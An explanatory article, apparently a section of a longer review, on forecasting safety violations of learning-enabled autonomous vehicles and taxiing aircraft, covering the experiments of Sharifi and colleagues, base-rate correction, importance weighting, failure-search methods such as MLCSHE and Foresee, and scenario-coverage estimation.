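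Sharifi and colleagues tested several window lengths, using horizons of 3 and 12 seconds, each with lookbacks one, three and nine times as long. The shortest windows covered 6 seconds and the longest 120, so a 200-second run contains 195 of the shortest but 81 of the longest. For the heading requirement, a 3-second lookback contained too little information for any of their forecasters to work well. At the 3-second horizon, longer lookbacks improved the best forecaster's predictions of violations, and the researchers recommend the longest one if the aircraft's computer has enough memory. They left out horizons beyond 12 seconds because so many of the longer windows contained a violation that comparing them with the short ones would have been unfair.

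### Reusing lane-keeping records from an earlier study

The lane-keeping data came from 31 laps around one track in the Udacity simulator. Stocco and others had recorded one lap in clear weather and ten each in fog, rain and snow, with the intensity rising in steps of 10%. The learned component was a network based on Nvidia's Dave-2 design, which estimates a steering angle from a camera image. Sharifi and colleagues calculated the safety metric from the recorded distance to the lane centre. They set the limit at 5 metres, where the car is less than half a metre from the edge of the track.

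Whenever the car left the track completely during these laps, the simulator put it back at the next waypoint and the lap went on. This created a jump in the time series. A forecaster trained across the jump would learn that a car that has just left the road can suddenly reappear near the middle of the lane. Sharifi and colleagues therefore cut each lap at these points, which produced pieces lasting from 5 seconds to more than 100. They discarded pieces under 15 seconds and split the long ones, which left 175 episodes averaging 17.5 seconds.

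The episodes last about 51 minutes in total, roughly 0.8% of the taxiing data and about as long as 15 taxi runs. The researchers could use a lookback of only 3 seconds because longer windows would have left too few examples.

#### Did the cut remove the fastest failures?

Sharifi and colleagues discarded pieces shorter than 15 seconds because they contained too few time steps for training and testing. They do not discuss which failures this removed, but we can infer it from how they cut the laps. Each piece begins at the start of a lap or just after a reset, and ends when the car leaves the track or finishes the lap. Such short pieces therefore usually ended because the car left the track, and the only exceptions are those in which it finished the lap. So the discarded pieces were probably mostly failures that happened soon after a start or reset. Many may have come from the heaviest fog,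 rain and snow, although the paper gives no breakdown by weather.

How much this matters depends on why those failures were quick. If the car had just returned to the track in an awkward position, the reset partly caused the failure, and a real car would rarely fail that way. If dense fog made the network steer off the road within seconds, the forecaster lost some of its most valuable training examples, because fast failures leave the least time for a warning.

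The 15-second limit probably comes from how the researchers split each episode. They reserved the last fifth for testing, and a fifth of 15 seconds is 3 seconds, exactly one horizon. If they had instead assigned whole episodes to either training or testing, 6 seconds would have been enough for one lookback and one horizon, and they could have kept many of the quick failures.

When an episode ended with the car leaving the track, the same division also put the episode's last 3 or 4 seconds into the test data. The forecaster therefore trained mostly on the approach to such failures and on violations from which the car recovered, and rarely on the departure itself. This may have made the lane-keeping test unnecessarily hard.

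### How well the best forecaster did

Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models from GluonTS, an open-source library:

- DeepAR forecasts one second, treats that forecast as if it had really happened, and uses it to forecast the next. Errors can therefore build up over the horizon. It cannot take in the learned component's outputs, so it works only from the scenario and past values of the safety metric.
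- Seq2Seq compresses the lookback with one network and turns the result into a forecast for the whole horizon with another.
- MQCNN works in a similar way but is designed to produce several quantiles at once.
- The Temporal Fusion Transformer also forecasts the whole horizon at once. It uses attention, a technique that gives more weight to the past moments that are most useful for the forecast.

They trained each model 30 times, because training is partly random, and averaged the results. The Temporal Fusion Transformer performed best overall at the 3-second horizon. The table gives its results at the 0.995-quantile. The paper does not give the number of violating windows in the test data, but it can be calculated from the recall and the number of missed windows. For heading, for example, the forecaster missed 6.8% of the violating windows, an average of 153.9, so there were about 2,270 in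 total.

| | Taxiing, centreline | Taxiing, heading | Lane keeping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs or episodes | 1,996 | 1,996 | 175 |
| Share with a violation in the test part | 52% | 21.9% | 33.7% |
| Violating windows in the test part | about 48,800 | about 2,270 | about 149 |
| Missed windows | 16.8 | 153.9 | 2.2 |
| False alarms | 4,026 | 4,809 | 97 |
| Recall | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.985 |
| Precision | 0.924 | 0.308 | 0.605 |

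The researchers conclude that a training set needs a large number of diverse violations. The centreline case fits this conclusion, with the most violations and the best results. But the heading case has more than a hundred times as much data as the lane-keeping case and only half the precision, so dataset size alone can't explain the results.

The heading forecaster has much lower precision than the other taxiing forecaster, mostly because there were so few real heading violations. The two forecasters ran on the same aircraft over the same seconds and raised similar numbers of false alarms, 4,026 and 4,809, even though the heading forecaster had about 46,500 more safe windows in which it could have raised one. If there had been 48,800 heading violations, with the same recall and number of false alarms, its precision would have been about 90%. Violations are even rarer in real operation, so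 precision there would be much lower.

#### Warnings and violations already under way

The perfect recall for the centreline should also be read with care, because a window counts as violating if the metric reaches zero at any point in the horizon, even if the aircraft is already past the limit when the forecast begins. About 1,038 runs had a violation in the test part, with an average of 47 violating windows each, so most of these windows must come from aircraft that were already past the limit. (Only about 38 windows fit into the last fifth of an average run, so either these runs lasted longer than average or the study counted windows slightly differently.)

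It is easy to forecast that an aircraft already outside the limit will still be outside it a second later. A useful warning has to come before the crossing, and with a 3-second horizon only three windows per crossing allow that. If each of the 1,038 runs crossed the limit once during the test part, that makes about 3,100 windows, or 6% of the total. A trivial rule that raised an alarm whenever the aircraft was already outside the limit would catch the other 94%. The median forecasts of the four models had recalls between 95% and 98.5%, only slightly better than this rule.

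The Temporal Fusion Transformer still does well by this measure at the upper quantile. Even if all 17 of its misses fell within those 3,100 windows, it would have missed only about 0.5% of them. Its median forecast missed 729 windows, which could be up to 23% of them. These estimates assume one crossing per run. If many aircraft had crossed the line before the test part began, there would be fewer real warnings to give, and the 17 misses could be a larger share of them.

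Heading violations were much shorter, with about five violating windows for each run that had any. By the same reasoning, more than half of those windows came before the crossing. The forecaster's recall of 0.932 is therefore a better measure of its ability to warn in advance than the perfect score for the centreline. Much the same is probably true of lane keeping, because a car past the 5-metre limit is so close to the edge that it must soon either move back or leave the track.

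#### Other differences between the three cases

*Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, lists the average errors of the forecasts. For the median forecast, the total error divided by the total size of the values to be forecast was 1.2% for distance from the centreline, 37.9% for heading and 22.6% for lane keeping. The comparison is rough because the measure depends on how large the values are, but it suggests that heading is inherently harder to forecast. This makes sense because an aircraft's distance from the centreline changes gradually as it travels at an angle, while its heading responds to every turn of the wheel.

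Lane keeping also used a different vehicle, simulator and network, and a lookback of 3 seconds instead of 9. The researchers suspect that the Temporal Fusion Transformer suffered most from the small dataset, because such models usually need a lot of training data. The comparison can't confirm this because so much else changed. A simple test would be to retrain the centreline forecaster on 15 of the taxi runs and see how far its results fall. To measure the effect of violations alone, engineers could replace some of the runs that contain a violation with an equal number of safe ones.

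It is just as hard to tell how much the learned component's outputs contributed. At the 3-second horizon, DeepAR, which did not have them, matched the recall of 1.000 for the centreline but raised almost 19,900 false alarms, about five times as many as the Temporal Fusion Transformer. But at 12 seconds, DeepAR was the most accurate of the four models. The outputs evidently aren't essential for a good forecast at that range, though DeepAR differs from the other models in its design as well as its inputs. Training the Temporal Fusion Transformer with and without the outputs would test their contribution directly.

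Most of the study's margins of error are very small. The margin for lane-keeping recall is ±0.0022. But these margins come from training the same model 30 times on the same data, so they measure how much the results depend on chance in training. They don't measure how much the results would change with a different set of simulated runs. Only about 59 lane-keeping episodes in the test set had a violation. If the 2.2 missed windows all belonged to one episode, the forecaster missed one failure in 59, and a 95% confidence interval for the share of missed failures would run from almost zero to about 9%.

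All of this took place in simulation. Sharifi and colleagues measured the forecaster's speed at about 2 milliseconds per forecast, but on a data-centre processor rather than the kind of computer a vehicle would carry.

### A test on the last fifth of every run

The researchers split each series by time, using the first 70% for training, the next 10% for choosing the models' settings, and the last 20% for testing. They then retrained the chosen model on the first 80%. For a 200-second taxi run, the forecaster therefore learned from the first 160 seconds and forecast the last 40. The researchers report that 52% of the scenarios have a centreline violation "in their test set", which implies that they split every run this way.

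Splitting by time is standard practice in forecasting. If engineers assigned windows to the training and test data at random, a test window could share 11 of its 12 seconds with a training window, so the forecaster would have been trained on most of the answer. Splitting by time prevents this and keeps the model from training on the future of the series it has to forecast. It suits, for example, a power company forecasting next month's demand in the same city.

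A taxi run, in contrast, ends when the aircraft reaches its destination. The next run starts from a new position, perhaps in different weather, and none of its data is in the forecaster's training set. The paper reports no test on runs that were entirely left out of training, so its scores don't directly measure how well the forecaster would do on the next run.

The scores could be too high for two reasons. First, the aircraft often continues at the end of a run what it was doing earlier. If it was following an imaginary line at 150 seconds, it was probably still following it at 170, and the forecaster had trained on the earlier part of the same deviation. Second, the forecaster receives each run's scenario values, its starting position and heading, as inputs. In principle these values can identify the run, and a flexible model could learn that the run with a particular combination ends up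 6 metres to the left. It would then do well on that run but learn little that helped with a new one. It is unknown whether this happened, and a test on the same 1,996 runs couldn't reveal it.

The test also leaves out most of each run, including the first seconds, when the starting errors have their strongest effect and the aircraft has to steer back towards the centreline. A forecaster could raise constant false alarms or miss violations at the start of every run without affecting the published scores.

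The scores still show that an aircraft's recent history contains enough information to forecast its distance from the centreline 3 seconds ahead, at least in runs whose earlier parts the forecaster was trained on. They also allow a fair comparison of the four models, because all were given the same test, although a model that is better at memorising runs would have an advantage.

A stricter test would need no new simulations, because Sharifi and colleagues have made their taxiing data public. Anyone could set aside a fifth of the runs, about 400, train a forecaster on the rest and test it on the full length of those 400. About 208 of them would contain a late centreline violation if the proportions stayed the same. A harder test would set aside all runs with a certain kind of weather, to measure how well the forecaster works in conditions missing from its training data. For lane keeping,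 the test would have to set aside whole laps, because the episodes from one lap share the same weather. All 31 laps used the same track, so testing the forecaster on other roads would require new recordings.

### Cloudy afternoons

An average score can hide conditions in which a forecaster does badly. To find them, Sharifi and colleagues calculated an F₃ score for individual taxiing scenarios and fitted a regression tree to the results. A regression tree uses a series of simple conditions, such as whether the run took place in the afternoon, to divide the runs into groups with scores as similar as possible. Engineers can read the result as a list of rules, which is harder with a more complex model.

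The tree covered the Temporal Fusion Transformer's centreline forecasts at the 0.995 quantile, which had an overall F₃ score of 0.992. It found three groups with lower scores.

| Conditions | F₃ score |
| --- | --- |
| Afternoon, moderate or high cloud cover | 0.952 |
| Afternoon, little or no cloud | 0.973 |
| Morning, starting heading error between −10° and −7.5° | 0.984 |

The four scenario parameters explained 68% of the variation in the scores, so the forecaster's weak points are far from random.

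The fall from 0.992 to 0.952 could reflect a large increase in false alarms, because F₃ gives so much weight to recall that false alarms change it little. With perfect recall, an F₃ score of 0.992 corresponds to a precision of 92%, and a score of 0.952 to 66%. On a cloudy afternoon, one alarm in three could then be false, compared with about one in thirteen overall. More false alarms are the likelier explanation for the lower score, because the forecaster missed only 17 violating windows in the whole test. The tree doesn't show why there would be more. The light may make TinyTaxiNet's estimates less reliable, or violations may be less common in those runs, which would lower the precision even if the forecaster worked just as well.

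Sharifi and colleagues suggest that developers simulate more runs in the conditions where the forecaster is weak and retrain it on them. In the meantime, operators could watch the aircraft more closely on cloudy afternoons and take over if necessary. The retraining proposal is sensible because it adds runs where the forecaster can improve most, whereas Latin hypercube sampling spreads them evenly over easy and difficult conditions. The researchers leave it to future work.

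The tree can only find weaknesses that depend on the four recorded parameters, so it would not reveal that a forecaster fails on wet runways. Extra runs help only if the forecaster fails because it has had too few examples. If cloud makes the camera images so poor that the network's estimates no longer contain any warning of a violation, more runs on cloudy afternoons would not help. Developers could check whether extra runs help by adding them in stages and, after each stage, scoring the forecaster on cloudy afternoons it had not trained on.

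## How the share of failures in the data affects the forecasts

About half of the taxi runs and a third of the lane-keeping episodes contain a late violation, far more than in service. The base rate is the share of runs or windows that contain a violation. Its drop in service greatly affects the fraction of alarms that are false and what a forecast probability means, though it need not affect how well the forecaster distinguishes dangerous moments from safe ones.

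### Where the extra failures come from

Testers choose difficult conditions on purpose, such as the fog, rain and snow of the lane-keeping laps. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) uses 120 routes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, each with a hazard such as a car that runs a red light or an obstacle just after a turn. Before anyone had searched for failures, the research driving system InterFuser failed on 17 of these routes (14%) and another, TransFuser, failed on 9 (7.5%).

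Search methods raise the share of failures further because they use the results of earlier simulations to choose the next ones. Testers use these methods to save simulation time. If a simulation takes five minutes and one in 10,000 ends in a violation, random testing needs an average of 833 hours, or about 35 days, to find one failure.

### MLCSHE, a search for the edge of danger

In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023), Sharifi, Shin and colleagues developed MLCSHE, a method that searches for the hazard boundary, which separates safe combinations of scenario and component behaviour from those that lead to a violation. They tested it in CARLA on Pylot, an open-source driving system that has also driven a real car. Pylot had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front.

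MLCSHE doesn't test a particular obstacle detector. It replaces the detector's output with invented detections, for example a pedestrian who crosses the left half of the image, and the simulation shows how the rest of the car reacts. Seven numbers describe the scenario and 11 describe each of up to two detected obstacles, which makes 29 in total. The search works as follows:

1. It creates ten random scenarios and ten random sets of detections.
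2. It combines every scenario with every set of detections, simulates the 100 combinations and records which ones violate the requirement.
3. It gives each combination a score for closeness to the boundary, and each scenario or set of detections the best score of any combination it was part of.
4. It keeps the best scenario and up to two others that differ clearly from it, and does the same for the detections.
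5. It mixes and randomly changes the good candidates to create new ones, combines these mainly with the ones it kept, and returns to the simulation step.
6. After about 1,300 simulations, it lists the combinations that are close to the boundary and sufficiently different from each other.

Pedestrians in CARLA move randomly, so two nearly identical combinations can end differently, and the score accounts for this. Sharifi and colleagues therefore placed the boundary where 10% of similar combinations are unsafe. For each combination, MLCSHE calculates the unsafe share among similar ones it has already simulated, with a 95% confidence interval. The combination's score is the distance from 10% to the farther end of this interval, divided by 0.9, so lower is better.

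If 2 of 20 similar combinations were unsafe, the interval runs from 2.8% to 30.1%, and the score is (0.301 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.22. If 20 of 200 were unsafe, the share is the same, but the interval narrows to 6.6% to 14.9% and the score falls to 0.055. A score of 0.01 would require roughly 4,000 simulations of similar combinations, which is why no method in the study reached it.

The table gives the average number of distinct combinations that each method found over ten repetitions. The genetic algorithm evolves scenarios and detections together as one list of numbers.

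| Score below | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

MLCSHE found many more combinations except when the score had to be very low. At the strictest level, only the genetic algorithm found any, but Sharifi and colleagues note that these covered a small part of the boundary. The genetic algorithm had concentrated its simulations in one region, which narrowed the confidence intervals there and left other regions unexplored.

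The results come from one driving system and one requirement. They count the combinations found, not the violations a monitor later predicted. Sharifi's thesis includes both MLCSHE and the metric forecasters, but he did not train the forecasters on anything MLCSHE found.

The share of failures in such data depends on where engineers set the boundary, in this case 10%, so it does not measure how often failures happen on the road. A real detector might also never produce some of the invented detections. Sharifi and colleagues consider these harmless because the car will never encounter them. That is reasonable for a list of combinations to avoid, but in training data, impossible failures raise the base rate and teach the forecaster warning signs it will never need.

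### Forecasts that choose the next test

Naziri and Stocco use forecasts to decide what to simulate next. Their tool, Foresee, searches a failure-free run for near misses. Its forecaster needs no training. It uses positions, speeds and turning rates to calculate which vehicles or pedestrians crossed the car's path, or would have come within 2 metres of the car if it had moved slightly differently. Foresee ranks these moments by risk and cuts a clip of a few seconds around each of the top ones. It then simulates four variants of each clip, swapping the nearest vehicle for a different model or changing that vehicle's steering.

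With ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per run, Naziri and Stocco's Foresee found about 94 collisions for InterFuser and 28 for TransFuser. For InterFuser, choosing moments at random produced about 33 collisions, and choosing them with SelfOracle, the image-reconstruction monitor, produced about 65. An exhaustive search that made a clip around almost every second of every run found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours. Foresee found 40% of that number in 6.4 hours, about a tenth of the time.

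The failure rate in this experiment depends on whether one counts risky moments or the variants generated from them. InterFuser had 94 collisions from 274 risky moments, or 34%. Each moment led to several variants, and across both driving systems only 6.7% of the variants ended in a collision. Naziri and Stocco also combined Foresee with DriveFuzz, an existing tool that alters whole scenarios. After two rounds, the number of known InterFuser failures had risen from 17 to 81. Because the driving system stayed the same, this increase reflects the search effort rather than how dangerous the car is.

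### Alarms when violations are rare

Suppose a forecaster has a recall of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, meaning it raises an alarm in 2% of safe windows. The table shows how it would perform on a million windows from tests and a million from operation.

| | Tests: 30% precede a violation | Operation: 1 in 10,000 does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Windows before a violation | 300,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 297,000 | 99 |
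| Missed violations | 3,000 | 1 |
| Safe windows | 700,000 | 999,900 |
| False alarms | 14,000 | 19,998 |
| Precision | 95.5% | 0.5% |

The forecaster is equally good in both columns, but in operation it raises about 200 false alarms for each correct one. At one forecast per second, a 2% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm every 50 seconds, or four during a 200-second taxi run. Some would run together and feel like one long alarm, but a pilot would still stop paying attention. Engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct.

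The heading forecaster for the taxiing aircraft shows how much a different alarm threshold could help. The first three columns of the table below come from the tests by Sharifi and colleagues. The last column applies false-alarm rates, calculated from an assumed 38 test windows per run, to a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Quantile used for the alarm | Recall | Precision in the test | False alarms per correct alarm at 1 in 10,000 |
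| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.618 | 0.804 | about 76 |
| 0.95 | 0.815 | 0.515 | about 290 |
| 0.975 | 0.857 | 0.451 | about 380 |
| 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.308 | about 700 |

Even the median, which misses more than a third of the violations, would give about 76 false alarms for each correct alarm. The upper quantile is harder to justify when violations are rarer, because an operator who accepts two false alarms per correct one in a test may not accept 700.

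These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because safe windows in tests are harder to classify than safe windows in operation. A test set contains many near misses, while a working aircraft spends most of its time close to the centreline, where false alarms should be rare. If only 5% of safe windows in operation are as difficult as those in the tests, and the false-alarm rate in the rest is 0.01%, the overall rate falls from 2% to about 0.11% and precision rises from 0.5% to about 8%. That still means 11 false alarms for each correct one.

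### Correcting the probabilities

A higher base rate in training also makes the forecast probabilities too high. This is easiest to correct using odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 50% corresponds to odds of 1, and 90% to odds of 9.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a violation after looking at a window are

odds = prior odds × (how often such windows occur before violations / how often they occur otherwise).

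The prior odds depend only on the base rate. If the fraction in brackets is the same in training and operation, engineers can replace the old prior odds with the new ones:

corrected odds = forecast odds × (prior odds in operation / prior odds in training).

If 30% of training runs fail but only 1 in 10,000 runs fails in operation, the odds of failure are 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 in training and 0.0001/0.9999 ≈ 0.0001 in operation. Correcting a forecast for this difference means multiplying its odds by the operational odds divided by the training odds, which is about 0.000233. A forecast of 50% has odds of 1, so its corrected odds are also about 0.000233, a probability of about 0.023%, or roughly 1 in 4,300.

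| Forecast under a 30% base rate | Corrected for 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.023% |
| 90% | 0.21% |
| 99% | 2.3% |
| 99.9% | 19% |

The first row serves as a check on the correction, because a forecast equal to the original base rate adds no information and should become the new base rate, as it does. At the other end, a violation is more likely than not only if the original forecast was above about 99.98%. Forecasts of 99.9% and 99.99% become 19% and 70% after the correction, but few forecasters are accurate enough at such extremes to distinguish the two.

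The correction also changes the meaning of the upper-quantile rule. For a horizon of one second, the 0.995-quantile triggers an alarm when the forecast probability of a violation is at least 0.5%. Under the new base rate, this threshold corresponds to a risk of about 1 in 850,000, which hardly anyone would consider high enough to stop an aircraft.

### When the correction gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that failures and safe windows in the training data each look like those in operation, so only their proportions can differ. The assumption holds if engineers start from representative runs, keep every failure and discard most of the safe runs to save computing time. A search that finds only one kind of failure breaks it.

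Imagine that the taxiing aircraft has two kinds of violation in operation, each responsible for half of the total. In one, the network follows an imaginary line, and in the other, glare from a wet runway misleads it. The search found only the first kind. Suppose that glare appears before every violation of the second kind and in one in 1,000 safe windows. The true probability of a violation when there is glare is then

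0.00005 / (0.00005 + 0.001) ≈ 4.8%.

Glare appears only in safe runs in the forecaster's training data, so it might forecast a 0.1% chance of failure. The correction lowers this to about 1 in 4 million, which is roughly 200,000 times too low. For the imaginary line, the corrected odds are twice as high as they should be, because that failure makes up only half of the assumed base rate. A forecaster that handles one kind of failure well can therefore be useless for another, and testing it on runs from the same search would not reveal the problem.

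Real searches favour certain failures. When Naziri and Stocco tried Foresee in four more simulated towns, 181 of the 291 new collisions were side collisions and only 10 were frontal. The method probably contributed to this imbalance, because it often changes the steering of a vehicle that is already close to the car. The driving system also affects which failures occur. With Apollo, Baidu's driving software, 21 of 30 failures were collisions with objects such as walls and poles, because the car swerved away from other vehicles and began to wobble. A forecaster trained on the 291 collisions would have had few examples of this kind of failure.

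#### Choosing conditions instead of failures

The correction can also fail when testers have chosen difficult conditions, which is the more common situation. Suppose that a car leaves its lane in 50% of foggy windows and 0.1% of clear ones. Fog makes up half of the tests but only 1% of operation, so the base rate falls from about 25% in the tests to 0.6% in operation. A forecaster that receives the weather as an input correctly forecasts 50% in fog. The correction would lower this to 1.8%, but engineers should not apply it, because fog is just as dangerous in operation as in the tests.

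The taxiing data are closer to this second case, because Sharifi and colleagues chose the conditions of each run and not its outcome. The forecaster receives those conditions as inputs, so its probabilities could be right for each kind of weather even though the overall base rate is far too high. They would still be wrong if the finished product used a better network than the small one in the simulations. Data from MLCSHE fit neither case, because the search chooses combinations based on earlier outcomes and also generates the component's behaviour itself. Engineers therefore need to record how they selected their runs, because they can't tell from the base rate alone whether the probabilities need correcting.

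### Ranking moments and stating probabilities

Some uses of a forecaster require only a ranking, which the correction preserves because it multiplies all odds by the same number. A moment with a forecast of 90% still ranks above one with 50%, whatever the new base rate. Foresee needs only a ranking because it simulates the top few moments in each run. For InterFuser, Foresee's full ranking led to about 0.34 collisions per moment, compared with 0.09 when Naziri and Stocco took nearby vehicles in order of appearance.

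An operator can also set the alarm threshold by rank. If the aircraft should alert its pilot about once every 28 hours of taxiing, engineers can choose the threshold that one in 100,000 windows exceeds. They can find it using data from ordinary operation, even if that data contains no violations. This limits the number of alarms but doesn't measure how many are correct. It also depends on the forecaster ranking windows correctly, and the glare example shows that the forecaster can rank a dangerous moment near the bottom when its training data lacks that kind of failure.

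The operator needs a probability to decide whether to stop the aircraft, because they have to weigh the danger of continuing against the harm of a false alarm. If a missed violation is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, stopping makes sense above a probability of about 0.1%. An uncorrected forecast of 50% would justify stopping, but the corrected value of 0.023% would not. Where the correction is valid, the aircraft should stop only when the original forecast exceeds about 81%.

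### Failure-rich or representative data?

The main argument for failure-rich data is that they help a forecaster miss fewer violations. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a training set of 377,000 windows would contain only about 38 that precede a violation, perhaps from a dozen separate events. A forecaster could predict "no violation" every time and still be right 99.99% of the time. With failure-rich data, that strategy would be much less accurate, and collecting enough violations would take far fewer simulations.

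If representative data contain enough failures to learn from, a forecaster trained on them gives correct probabilities and a realistic number of false alarms. The data also include the long, uneventful stretches that search methods skip, which make up nearly all of a deployed forecaster's operating time.

Developers can train on failure-rich runs and then measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary ones, which are easy to collect. At a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 independent safe windows would contain about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. Because neighbouring windows overlap, collecting that many independent ones would take considerably more than 28 hours of driving or taxiing, but it wouldn't require any violations. A representative set is also useful for conformal calibration, which adjusts a forecaster's safety margins using its errors on fresh runs. For most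 developers, using separate data in this way seems the best choice, as long as the search for failures has found more than one kind.

#### Importance weighting

Importance weighting tries to get representative results from unrepresentative data. Each run counts in proportion to

weight = probability of such a run in operation / probability of such a run in the data.

If fog makes up 50% of the tests and 1% of operation, a foggy run gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a clear run 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Engineers can use these weights when they train the forecaster or calculate precision and recall.

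Reweighting the runs to match operation increases the variance of the estimate, because a few heavily weighted runs can dominate it. A common measure of the remaining information is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Suppose a search ran 990 of its 1,000 simulations under conditions that make up 5% of operation, and only 10 under the conditions that make up the other 95%. Those 10 runs get a weight of 95 each, and the other 990 get about 0.05 each. The effective sample size is about 11, so the estimate is nearly as uncertain as one from 11 representative runs.

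Weighting by outcome creates a different problem, because the failures found by the search would then have little effect on training. If violations occur in 30% of training windows but only 1 in 10,000 windows in operation, each violating window gets a weight of 0.00033, so three thousand of them together count as much as one ordinary window. Weights are therefore more useful for checking a forecaster than for training it.

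To weight the runs, engineers also need to know how likely each one was to enter the data. The weights are easy to calculate for the taxiing runs, because Latin hypercube sampling spreads the runs evenly and an airport's weather records show how often each condition occurs. MLCSHE builds each generation of tests from the last, so nobody knows how likely it was to try a given combination of conditions, and the weights would have to be estimated.

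Some search methods also track probabilities. Sharifi and colleagues describe neural bridge sampling, a method by Sinha and others that splits a rare event into a chain of more common steps. If one taxi run in ten drifts 2 metres from the centreline, one in ten of those reaches 3 metres, one in ten of those 4 metres, and one in ten of those 5 metres, which counts as a violation, then the probability of a violation is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Each step is frequent enough to measure with a moderate number of simulations. The result applies to the conditions that the engineers put into the simulator. Neither this method nor any set of weights can account for a condition that appears in none of the runs.

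## Which situations the simulated runs cover

A situation can be missing from a forecaster's training data for three reasons. The engineers may have varied the right quantities but never simulated that combination of values. They may never have varied a quantity that matters, such as how wet the runway is. Or they may have simulated the right conditions, but with an older version of the system that behaved differently. Running more of the same simulations fixes only the first problem.

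### Combinations of values

If engineers divide the range of each of the four taxiing parameters into ten intervals, there are 10,000 combinations of intervals, or cells, and 1,996 runs can reach at most a fifth of them. Runs placed at random would reach about 1,810 cells, because some would share a cell. Latin hypercube sampling changes this little, because it spreads the runs along each parameter separately. With ten parameters there are ten billion cells, and at 200 seconds per run, one simulator would need about 63,000 years to cover each cell once.

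These totals exaggerate the problem, because few dangers depend on every parameter. The table shows the coverage from 1,996 random runs when a danger depends on only some of the parameters.

| Parameters the danger depends on | Cells | Average runs per cell | Empty cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | none |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | almost none |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 | about 14% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.2 | about 82% |

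The figures for pairs of parameters are the same whether the scenario has four parameters or ten. The cloudy afternoons on which the taxiing forecaster did worst combine two parameters, so the data contain plenty of them. A danger that also requires a start far to the left and a heading to the right depends on four parameters, and most cells for that combination contain a couple of runs or none. Empty cells do little harm where the aircraft's behaviour changes gradually from one cell to the next, because the forecaster can interpolate, but it can't do so near a hazard boundary, where the behaviour changes abruptly.

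For cars on public roads, *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* converts the distance a car would have to drive in a road test into an equivalent number of scenarios, and estimates how many scenarios developers can feasibly simulate. The required number is about ten times the feasible number. This approach is less pessimistic than counting cells. The gap is still serious, but better methods could close it.

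### Has every type of scenario appeared?

A grid of cells can cover only the situations on the list used to build it. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to check whether such a list is complete. They treat the check as a coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets of football stickers a collector must buy to get the full set. Each recorded stretch of driving is a packet, and the sticker inside is its scenario type, such as a lane change or emergency braking.

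A sticker collector has an album with an empty space for each missing player. Developers have no album, so Hauer and colleagues add an imaginary type that nobody has seen and calculate how much driving should have revealed it:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate the share of each.
2. Add an imaginary type with a small probability, p_new, and scale the other shares down so that the total is still 1.
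3. Draw types at random on a computer until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one, and note the number of draws.
4. Repeat this many times and find the number S that was enough in 95% of the repetitions.
5. If the real recordings contain more than S scenarios and no unknown type has turned up, conclude that the list contains every type at least as common as the imaginary one.

Suppose an airport's taxi trips fall into three types that make up 60%, 30% and 10% of trips, and the imaginary type makes up 1%. The probability that none of n trips is of the imaginary type is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. By then the three known types are practically certain to have appeared, so S is about 299. In general, S is close to 3/p_new. If p_new is 1 in 1,000, S is about 3,000, and simulations by Hauer and colleagues gave 2,991 for a list of 15 types and 3,001 for a list of 45.

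The number of types on the list hardly matters as long as every known type is more common than the imaginary one. For an invented city with 30 types, the rarest of which had a probability of 1 in 10,000, S rose to 46,007.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to drone footage of traffic on German motorways. A neural network sorted 9,841 three-second scenes into categories. With 64 categories, they needed 3,853 scenes to rule out a missing type that occurs in 1 in 1,000 scenes. With 253 categories, they needed 35,773, more than three times the number they had. They conclude, contrary to Hauer and colleagues, that the number of categories matters.

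The two results probably agree better than this suggests. Finer sorting creates rare categories, and a category with one scene out of 9,841 has an estimated probability of about 1 in 10,000. That category alone raises the requirement to about 30,000 scenes, just as the rare types did in the invented city. Coarse sorting is a bigger problem because developers can use it to make a dataset look complete. If every lane change belongs to one type, a single lane change on a dry, empty road is enough for that type to count as covered.

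The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

- It treats the scenarios as independent draws with fixed probabilities, whereas all the scenarios from one morning's drive share the same weather and many of the same roads.
- The recordings have to represent the whole area of operation. Hauer and colleagues warn against collecting all the data on one straight 10-kilometre stretch of motorway. Roßberg and colleagues selected roughly equal numbers of scenes in which the car stayed in its lane, changed to the left and changed to the right, so their frequencies are not those of real traffic.
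- Somebody has to notice a new type when it appears. One of the distributions that Hauer and colleagues used comes from American driving data that researchers had sorted by hand into six types, and they point out that such a fixed list prevents the discovery of a seventh.

The last difficulty also affects methods that describe scenarios with tags, such as the one in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024). Roßberg and colleagues object that these methods can't detect a situation that nobody has written a tag for.

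The method works only on recordings of real operation, because a simulator can't produce a type of situation that its engineers left out. Applied to the 1,996 simulated taxi runs, it would formally rule out any missing type with a probability above about 0.15%, but that result would be meaningless because no unknown type could have appeared in those runs.

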